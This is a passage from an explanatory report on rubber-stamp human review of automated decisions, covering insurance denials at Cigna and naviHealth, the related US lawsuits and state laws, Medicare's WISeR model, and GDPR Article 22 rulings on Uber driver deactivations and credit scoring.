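Kuo and colleagues don't name the county, but their description closely matches Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Under the county's current policy, set out in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), applicants cannot opt out of the score if the county has enough data. But staff will "always have the option" of discussing a case with colleagues and prioritising the person if the score doesn't fit what they have heard. A housing coordinator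 makes the final decision about referrals. The county does not say how often staff use this option or how often it changes the result, so it is unclear whether the discouragement has stopped.

The county also changed the software in 2025, adding a prediction of whether the person would be homeless again within a year. In its methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the county acknowledges that the earlier version had not effectively prioritised the people at highest risk of returning to homelessness. The workers who doubted the scores therefore had some justification, at least on this point.

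The questionnaire they were supposed to avoid may not be much worse than the main tool. The county measures accuracy on a scale where 50 per cent is no better than a coin toss and 100 per cent is perfect. In its published tables, the questionnaire scores 78 per cent for predicting psychiatric stays and the main tool scores 71, but for predicting homelessness the questionnaire scores only 55 and the main tool 68. The comparison is uncertain because the county's text describes the main tool as slightly more accurate overall and reports higher figures for it than the tables do. This uncertainty matters because a worker deciding whether to challenge a score needs to know which assessment is more likely to be right.

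## Health-insurance denials that people sign or deliver

Many US states require a doctor to review a health claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The doctor works for the insurer and never meets the patient, but the denial isn't valid without the doctor's signature. When an older person is recovering in a nursing home, the insurer's care coordinator discusses the stay with them and plans what happens afterwards, but has no authority to refuse coverage.

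If software does most of the deciding, the doctor rubber-stamps the result, as in Wagner's quasi-automation, and the coordinator comes close to being a face-keeper.

### The doctors who signed at Cigna

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent pain in his bones. In late 2021 a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors who review its claims, had signed the denial letter. In 2023 ProPublica investigated the company with The Capitol Forum and learned from internal records that the same doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

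Cigna was using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses, and an algorithm compares each claim with the list. If the procedure doesn't match the diagnosis, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it in a batch to a medical director. Former employees said the medical director then signed the whole batch electronically without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

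Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

The system made it worthwhile to refuse small claims because the doctors no longer opened the files. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led its development, told ProPublica that such claims had previously cost more to review than to pay. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Cigna went ahead, despite warning in its own presentation of "a negative customer experience".

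Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. Cigna added that the reviews take place after treatment, so PxDx never prevents anyone from receiving care. That is true of the treatment under review, though the patient may still have to pay for it. A matching list can speed up approvals as well as denials, so Cigna's account of PxDx's purpose could be partly right, but ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, was unconvinced by Cigna's account because the company had already been paying these claims before it introduced PxDx.

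Muney defended the denials, saying that the list identified unnecessary or even harmful care that Cigna was entitled to refuse, and that making doctors examine every case would add to the cost of medicine. This is a reasonable argument for a published rule about which tests a plan covers, but a weaker one for putting a doctor's name on the letter, because the signature suggests that a physician has considered the patient's case.

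The people who wrote the list made the decision, and the patient learned of it in a letter from a doctor. That doctor may have had the formal power to remove a claim from the batch, but had no patient record on screen on which to base that choice. Some Cigna executives wondered whether this met the legal requirement for a medical review, and a former official said the company's lawyers had approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was truly rubber-stamping the software's output would have trouble complying with state law.

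### The coordinators at naviHealth

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that older Americans can choose instead of government-run Medicare. Many of them pay naviHealth, which UnitedHealth acquired in 2020, to manage patients' care after they leave the hospital. naviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home.

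Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, described a patient named Walter, for whom the tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited this estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and two days later her insurer refused to pay for a longer stay. The director might have reached the same view without the estimate, but somebody had put it into a medical assessment of whether she should stay.

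STAT also obtained documents about the coordinators' targets. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted, and narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3 per cent is about 12 hours and 1 per cent is about four hours. Case managers who missed the target could be disciplined or dismissed. One former case manager said naviHealth dismissed her for missing it and for falling behind on her paperwork.

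The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which describes STAT's series, calls the 1 per cent figure an overall target. If the target applied to the average across many patients, a coordinator could let one person stay longer but would need others to leave early to compensate.

UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was just a guide. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". This could be literally true even if the targets had the effect STAT described. If the people who manage patients' stays have to match the software's estimates, it can influence when patients go home without issuing any denials.

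UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that coordinators may approve further care but may not deny it. If they can't establish that a longer stay is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who decides. The bankers in Lee and colleagues' study had no such power to approve. But if STAT's account of the targets is right, coordinators who approve care too often risk losing their jobs.

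The estimates may also be a poor measure of what patients need. Futurism quotes Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, telling STAT that length of stay is not a biological variable. Some people leave a nursing home because they have poor insurance or can't afford to stay. An algorithm trained on their records will predict short stays for similar patients, even if the earlier patients left too soon.

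Medicare rules require a nursing home to give the patient written notice that coverage is ending, normally at least two days in advance. A nurse or administrator may therefore have to deliver an insurer's decision that the home's clinicians oppose. The home can support an appeal but can't make the insurer pay.

### The lawsuits

Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in May 2022, and his family says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care after about 19 days. His estate and several other patients or their representatives are suing UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a proposed class action that began in November 2023. In its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover Lokken's later care but denies the central allegations about nH Predict.

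| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth says | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who denies coverage? | In practice, nH Predict | Only medical directors, without relying on nH Predict | Nothing yet |
| Can staff depart from the prediction? | No, the company disciplines or dismisses those who do | It denies this | Nothing yet, but UnitedHealth must hand over relevant records |
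| Did UnitedHealth break its contracts? | Yes, because they promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians | It denies this | The claim can go ahead |

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrode them. He let the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith proceed. The company's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether the company kept that promise and need not decide how much care each patient needed. The outcome could depend on how much a physician has to do before a decision counts as the physician's own.

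The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) rejected UnitedHealth's argument that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because only medical directors can deny coverage. The order requires the company to produce records on how it has evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. UnitedHealth must also produce documents about the goals of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and about the savings UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth. It doesn't have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. The court said it was not deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

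Little of this material is public. By February 2026 UnitedHealth had given the plaintiffs more than 5,500 documents. A *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026) concerns which related court filings should stay confidential. The most informative public evidence so far is sworn statements by naviHealth managers, which support the company's case but also describe the work in some detail.

According to these statements, naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators who review continuing stays, 460 clinicians who review requests for admission, and the equivalent of 122 full-time medical directors. Coordinators use nH Predict to help set dates for reviewing a patient's need for care, although they can choose other dates. The tool can therefore affect when someone first considers whether a patient should leave, even if it doesn't affect the decision. Until May 2023, staff who referred a request for admission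 to a medical director also ran an nH Predict report. UnitedHealth says the medical directors never relied on these reports to deny care.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) also cites a 2024 US Senate subcommittee report, in which UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The timing fits the plaintiffs' case, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth in July 2019. But it started using naviHealth's reviewers and its tool, nH Predict, at the same time, and the reviewers might have refused more requests even without the tool. The increase also includes types of facility for which UnitedHealth says it never used nH Predict.

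By August 2026 the court had not certified a class, and the two sides were arguing over damages. The plaintiffs say they paid too much for insurance that didn't include the promised reviews, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from challenging a price that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add this defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Georgetown Law also lists a Kentucky suit against Humana, another Medicare Advantage insurer.

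In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, members of Cigna's plans allege that its PxDx system denied them the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that California's insurance regulations require. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna describes the system as a way to check billing codes. In 2025 a federal court in California allowed part of the case to continue, finding it plausible that Cigna had broken the terms of a plan that left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director. The ruling did not settle what Cigna's doctors did, because courts assume at this stage that a plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

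### What appeal figures show

Van Terheyden appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show a previous vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He then went to an independent reviewer, who ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Statistics that counted only first appeals would have recorded this denial as correct.

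In 2024, the most recent year with annual figures, Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly denied about 4.1 million requests for prior authorization, according to a January 2026 analysis by KFF, a health-policy organisation. Prior authorization means that the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed decisions.

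For every 1,000 denials, therefore:

- 115 led to an appeal;
- 93 of those appeals succeeded at least in part, and 22 failed;
- 885 denials went unchallenged.

In a recent motion, the Lokken plaintiffs say that over 80 per cent of the prior-authorization denials that people appealed were reversed. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they argue that the reversals make it obvious the algorithm wrongly denies coverage. The figure covers only appealed denials, so it does not show that about 80 per cent of all denials were wrong. UnitedHealth disputes that the figure describes its own denials, and says that part of the allegation seems to rest on data for the whole market.

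Even if the figure is right, it describes only the 115 denials that people appealed. The error rate among all 1,000 denials depends mostly on the other 885, even if every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one confirmed a sound decision.

| Share of the 885 unchallenged denials that were wrong | Wrong denials among them | Wrong denials in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 |
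| 20 per cent | 177 | 270 |
| 80.7 per cent, as among the appeals | 714 | 807 |
| All | 885 | 978 |

The appeal figures are compatible with every row, from an error rate of about 9 per cent to one of about 98 per cent.

Appealed denials may include an unusually large share of mistakes, because a doctor is more likely to help with an appeal if the records clearly support the patient. But some patients with good cases never appeal because they are too ill or confused, or have nobody to help them. Such patients are common in nursing homes, and their cases could make the error rate among unchallenged denials higher than it appears.

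The outcome of an appeal is also an imperfect measure of error. If a doctor sends a missing test result with the appeal, the first reviewer may have been right to refuse on the information available. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the bill is too small to be worth disputing.

A sound estimate of the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this in a 2022 report on denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week of June 2019. Its reviewers found that 13 per cent of the denied requests for prior authorization met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, 130 of every 1,000 denials would be wrong, far fewer than the 807 one gets by applying the success rate of appeals to all denials. The study is older than the appeal figures and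 covers all kinds of care, so it can't give an error rate for nH Predict.

Even an error rate of 13 per cent would have meant more than 500,000 wrong denials in 2024, and only patients who appealed could have had theirs corrected.

Low appeal rates also help explain why a system like PxDx can pay for itself. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, the 17,800 extra refusals of the nerve test would lead to 890 appeals. If Cigna lost them all, it would pay about $120,000 in claims, at $135 each, plus the cost of handling the appeals, while it expected to save $2.4 million. In Dukes and Zhu's model of call centres, companies likewise save money when customers with valid complaints give up.

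Nursing-home patients have a separate, faster appeal to an independent organisation, but normally have to request it by noon on the day before their coverage ends. If they stay and lose, they may have to pay for the extra days themselves. For somebody who can't afford that, even a good chance of winning may not justify the risk.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded to these controversies with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. The law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Maryland adopted similar rules later in 2025, and other states have passed their own versions.

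A signature proves only that a clinician was present. To have real influence on a decision, the clinician also needs enough time, relevant information and the power to disagree with the software.

| Law | Time for each case | Information | Power to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | No minimum | The clinician must consider the individual patient's case | Only the clinician may decide on medical necessity |
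| Arizona HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | No minimum | A medical director must review each denial individually | The director must use independent judgement and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation |
| Texas SB 815, in force since September 2025 | No minimum | No new requirement | Software may not make a refusal, even in part |
| Nebraska LB 77, in force since January 2026 | No minimum | No new requirement for what the reviewer reads | Software may not be the sole basis for a refusal |

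Nebraska's rule on software comes closest to requiring only that a person be present, since an insurer could argue that a brief human check gave the decision a second basis. Texas goes further by barring automated systems from any part in a refusal, and its insurance commissioner can audit how companies use them. But an insurer could still say that its software only sorted the claims and that a doctor refused them.

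The California and Arizona laws apply more clearly to PxDx, as ProPublica described it, than to rushed reviews. A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file has not considered anyone's medical history or reviewed each case individually. But neither law says how long a proper review should take, so a doctor who opened every file for 20 seconds would be harder to challenge, even if that was too short to understand a complicated case. Regulators could look for rushed reviews by asking insurers for the kind of timing records that ProPublica obtained.

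Under a California rule that predates SB 1120, when a plan refuses a request, it must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A conversation with the reviewer is a better test of whether they know the case than a signature is, and it may change the decision without a formal appeal.

These laws would do less about the pressure that STAT described at naviHealth. They concern the clinician who refuses care, whereas the targets applied to coordinators, who either approve a stay or refer it to that clinician, the medical director. Even if the medical director examined every referred case carefully, the coordinators could still have a reason to refer too many. UnitedHealth has offered to produce documents showing that it doesn't pay medical directors according to how many requests they deny, but those documents wouldn't address the allegation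 about coordinators.

State laws also have limited reach. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans' coverage decisions and shields many employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. SB 1120 therefore wouldn't have helped the Lokken plaintiffs, even those who lived in California.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage do require a physician or other appropriate professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, added in guidance that a predicted length of stay is not enough to justify ending nursing-home coverage. The insurer has to assess the patient's current condition first. This tests the reviewer's information, but CMS set no minimum time and did not forbid targets based on predictions. (General laws on human review of automated decisions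 raise similar questions outside healthcare.)

### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026 CMS began using private companies and AI to review some treatments in traditional Medicare, which had previously required prior authorization for very few services. The programme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS chose treatments it considered vulnerable to waste or misuse, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and planned to run the model for six years.

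A doctor or hospital can ask the company for approval before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Software can help process a request, but only a licensed clinician can decide that the request doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules. The patient will probably hear about a refusal from their own doctor, who had no part in it. That doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence as many times as necessary, or ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. If the treatment goes ahead and Medicare refuses the claim, the usual Medicare appeals are available.

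WISeR gives the reviewing clinician medical records, Medicare's existing coverage rules, and the formal power to disagree with the software. Its deadlines for decisions protect patients from delay, but it sets no minimum time for the clinician to spend on a refusal. If the first review was careless, the chance to resubmit is more useful than the clinician's signature, provided that the patient's doctor has time to try again.

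CMS pays the companies a share of the money they save Medicare by preventing inappropriate care. If a company's share were 10 per cent, a refusal that prevented a $10,000 procedure would earn it $1,000, and an approval would earn it nothing. CMS adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work and says it will check their decisions, so a company that refused everything should not expect to profit. But a check that looked only at appeals would miss most mistakes if doctors and patients challenged as few refusals as they do in Medicare Advantage. CMS would also need to examine a random sample of refusals, and compare how long the clinicians spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software.

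## Uber dismissals and credit scores before European courts

The American laws on insurance denials each cover one industry in one place, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to every industry across the EU. It restricts important decisions that software makes alone, such as those about a loan, a job or a driver's account. The text is short, so judges have had to work out how much a person must do before software is no longer deciding alone, and which company is making the decision when one calculates a score and another acts on it.

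### What Article 22 prohibits and allows

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts. Its first ruling on the scope of Article 22 was the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The judges identified three conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

- There is a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the CJEU reads it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
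- The decision is based solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their reliability or finances.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The CJEU calls Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A company may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

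A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still give the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards, and the CJEU says these must include the same three rights. The company must also tell people that the decision is automated and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

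Human intervention under Article 22 can come after the decision. The software may refuse the application first, and a person looks at the case if the applicant asks. The article doesn't say how senior that person must be, how long they must spend on the case or how much power they must have to override the software.

### The incentive to add a person

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person makes the decision with software as an aid. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a barristers' note, says the word "solely" has long been a concern for this reason. A company may be able to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

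A lender could be tempted to have an employee confirm automated refusals with a click, because this can take less time than handling objections. Suppose its software refuses 100,000 applications a year under one of the exceptions. If 2 per cent of the applicants contest the refusal and an employee spends half an hour on each case, the lender needs 1,000 hours of work. Confirming all 100,000 refusals at ten seconds each would take only about 280 hours, and the lender would no longer have to hear objections or explain the logic under the special rules for automated decisions. Reviewing every refusal properly, at half an hour each, would take 50,000 hours.

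If courts accept a ten-second click as human involvement, the cheapest option is therefore the one that does least for applicants. The European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidance that a token gesture isn't enough. In the Uber cases, judges who hadn't seen the company's reviewers at work had to decide whether those reviewers had done more than that.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

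Uber closed the accounts of several drivers whom it accused of fraud, so they could no longer earn money through the app. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal ruling, the drivers received a notice but had no personal contact with anyone at Uber and no chance to give their side. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber told them the decision was final.

The drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspected fraud. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq, the company said that a specialised team then investigated each alert, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and confirmed or ruled out fraud. Uber said it closed an account only if two members of the team agreed.

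In March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation. It found that there had been "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the drivers' claim that the decisions were unlawfully automated.

A rule that two employees must agree doesn't show what either of them looked at. If both saw only the software's alert, the second approval added very little to the first, even though the rule sounds stricter than the arrangement at Cigna, where a single doctor signed whole batches of denials.

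The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion on 4 April 2023. Uber said that its team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case by hand, but the judges held that nothing demonstrated that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and had then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, explains that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated, so Article 22 applied.

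A conversation matters because the driver may know something that the software has no record of. Suppose the software flags a driver for apparently taking a long detour to raise the fare. The trip record shows the route, but only the driver may know that the police had closed a road. Two employees could study the record carefully and agree on the wrong answer without asking the driver.

Figures on how often the team cleared a driver would also have helped, though they would be harder to interpret. A team that confirms 99 per cent of alerts may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may be very accurate. A court would need to see some of the files to tell the difference.

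The case depended on who had the burden of proof, as many Robodebt cases did. Drivers could not see what reviewers did in an office in Kraków, so they would almost certainly have lost if they had needed to prove that the review had no substance. But the GDPR requires the company to demonstrate that it complies. The judges found a lack of evidence and did not establish that Uber's reviewers never read a file, so Uber might have won with better records. Courts in other countries don't have to follow the Amsterdam ruling, although they may find it persuasive.

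Software raised the suspicion, employees in Kraków formally made the decision, and the drivers received it in a notice. Nobody at Uber was a face-keeper, because nobody spoke to the drivers. As far as the court could tell, the Kraków employees' role was closer to what Wagner calls quasi-automation.

### What the drivers obtained

The appeal concerned access to information. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary, Metikoš (2023) covers three rulings that the court gave on the same day about Uber and a rival service, Ola, and says the judges largely granted the drivers' requests. In one case, drivers had also asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to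 understand the decisions.

On 5 October 2023, in a case involving two drivers, the district court confirmed that Uber had not fully complied, and Uber faced €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the union that backed the drivers. The drivers' lawyer complained that they had been fighting for the information for several years.

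A driver who learns which trips caused the alert can look for evidence to contest the decision, such as a receipt, a message from a passenger or a report of a closed road. But Uber still controls the account, and the driver may need another complaint or lawsuit to get it back.

In a separate case, drivers did win reinstatement. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an order of 14 April 2021 that gave Uber a week to restore their accounts and required it to pay €3,536.89 in costs. The court treated those dismissals as solely automated, a month after the other ruling had accepted Uber's account of its reviewers. Its decision was short, so it offers less guidance than the appeal ruling on how to judge a human review.

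### The fine of August 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber about €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing them. In the authority's view, nobody had reviewed these decisions. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes the fine as the second largest under the GDPR.

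The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions*, the Dutch authority led it because of the location of Uber's headquarters, and its French counterpart helped examine the evidence and the draft decision.

The authority distinguished temporary suspension from permanent deactivation. Uber's systems suspended drivers they flagged for possible fraud, for instance because of an apparently unnecessary detour. Persistently low passenger ratings could lead to deactivation. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

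Uber disputes much of this and says it will appeal. It told Reuters that the suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that few people were affected, since in 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud.

The temporary suspensions raise a question that the Kraków team did not, which is whether a provisional step can be significant enough to need a person. A company can let software take that step and save its human reviewers for the final decision. This seems reasonable if the provisional step does little harm, and an immediate block can protect passengers or stop a fraud. But a suspended driver loses income from the first day, and doesn't recover the week's earnings if a reviewer restores the account a week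 later. If the authority's decision is upheld on appeal, companies will have to consider whether their own provisional steps need a person.

The fine also gives companies a stronger reason not to use rubber-stamping reviewers. It is about 1,400 times the penalty for withholding information from the two drivers, because the authority based it on Uber's worldwide turnover rather than the number of people affected. But Reuters notes that courts often reduce or overturn such fines after years of appeals. Fines don't compensate drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

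### When a score is the decision

In the Uber cases, one company ran the software, employed the reviewers and closed the accounts. Lending decisions often involve two companies. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. It does this by comparing each person with others who have similar characteristics. Banks buy the scores and decide whom to lend to.

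A lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these details as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

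OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint, and she took it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The CJEU said in December 2023 that it could. Its reasoning followed the three conditions:

1. "Decision" is a broad term, and a calculated probability that somebody will repay a loan can fall within it.
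2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the score was a form of profiling.
3. The score affected OQ significantly, because lenders relied on it strongly. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases.

Under the second step, a case can still fall under Article 22 when a person at the bank is involved. Since the score is the decision, the test is whether a person took part in producing it. A loan officer who reads the score and signs the refusal acts only after it has been produced. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment the same way and notes that bank staff followed the score in almost every case.

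The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score. The bank might have to explain it but couldn't, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The loan officer in Lee and colleagues' study was in much the same position as the bank. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a European loan officer who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can at least name a company that has to give them. In the US, credit notices refer the applicant back to the lender.

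The bank is still responsible for choosing to use SCHUFA's scores and for setting the score below which it refuses a loan. One lender may accept a score of 90 that another considers too low, so neither SCHUFA nor the bank makes the whole decision.

### How strong is strong reliance?

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, argues that treating a score as a decision is less obviously right than the other points, and notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what banks do. The CJEU's conclusion would not follow if that description were wrong. SCHUFA's objection that its customers make the decisions would be sound for a bank that considers scores but often lends to people with low ones.

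The judges did not say what percentage counts as "almost all cases". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores seems to qualify, and one that refuses half probably doesn't, but anything in between is uncertain. A customer cannot tell where a particular bank falls, because only the bank knows how often its staff have overridden the score.

The finding also concerned low scores. Bank staff might examine applicants with good scores closely and refuse many of them for other reasons. The score's average effect across all applications would then look modest, even if a low score nearly always led to refusal. A regulator measuring reliance on the score should therefore look separately at people with low scores.

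A credit agency could respond by asking customers such as banks to confirm that they also consider other information. This would help applicants if bank staff had the authority and time to consider it. If a bank merely signed a form saying that its staff did, the process would again be quasi-automation, and both the agency and the bank would benefit.

Because OQ's score was an automated decision under Article 22, it was unlawful unless an exception applied. The only possible basis for an exception that the Wiesbaden court had identified was a provision of German data protection law on credit scoring, and the court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, so its judgment did not make credit scoring illegal.

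### A refusal over ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to which CK was not creditworthy enough.

CK asked how the company had reached that result. It said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also disclosed a score that, according to the administrative court in Vienna, showed very good credit standing. So either the operator had received a different assessment, or the explanation was incomplete.

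The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and the company went to court, arguing that the information it had not disclosed was protected as a trade secret. It lost in October 2019, in a ruling that became final. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, even though the company had supplied nothing further since. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

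An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the personal data it had used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

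In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Lawyers had long debated this because the word "explanation" appears in the preamble but not in Article 22. The court based the right on the separate right of access to information about the logic involved in automated decisions. People cannot express a useful view or contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

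The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The description has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company can't escape the duty by saying its system is too complicated to explain.

Because of the word "actually", Dun & Bradstreet has to explain any difference between the assessment that led to the refusal and the one CK received. A general description of how its scores normally work would not be enough.

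### Explaining what would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind one of the bankers in Lee and colleagues' study wanted.

For example, a company might tell a customer that it would have rated her creditworthy if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. She would learn which fact counted against her and roughly how much. She could correct the record if it was wrong, or wait and apply again if it was right.

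Some counterfactuals would not help a customer change the result. If a young customer learned that the result would have been different only if she were older, she could do nothing about it except wait. The information would still be useful, because she could ask whether the company may lawfully use age in that way.

A counterfactual can also be incomplete, because several changes might each have reversed the refusal and a company could mention only the least embarrassing one. The CJEU did not say how many a company should give. It said that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual sufficient, not that one always is.

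### Who gets to see a trade secret

Companies have a legitimate reason to protect their scoring methods. Competitors could copy a published formula, and applicants could learn to manipulate it. A counterfactual explanation reduces these risks because the applicant learns what mattered in their own case without seeing every weight in the formula.

If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see.

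Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not rule out access in advance like this. The GDPR's preamble also says that protecting trade secrets should not result in withholding all information.

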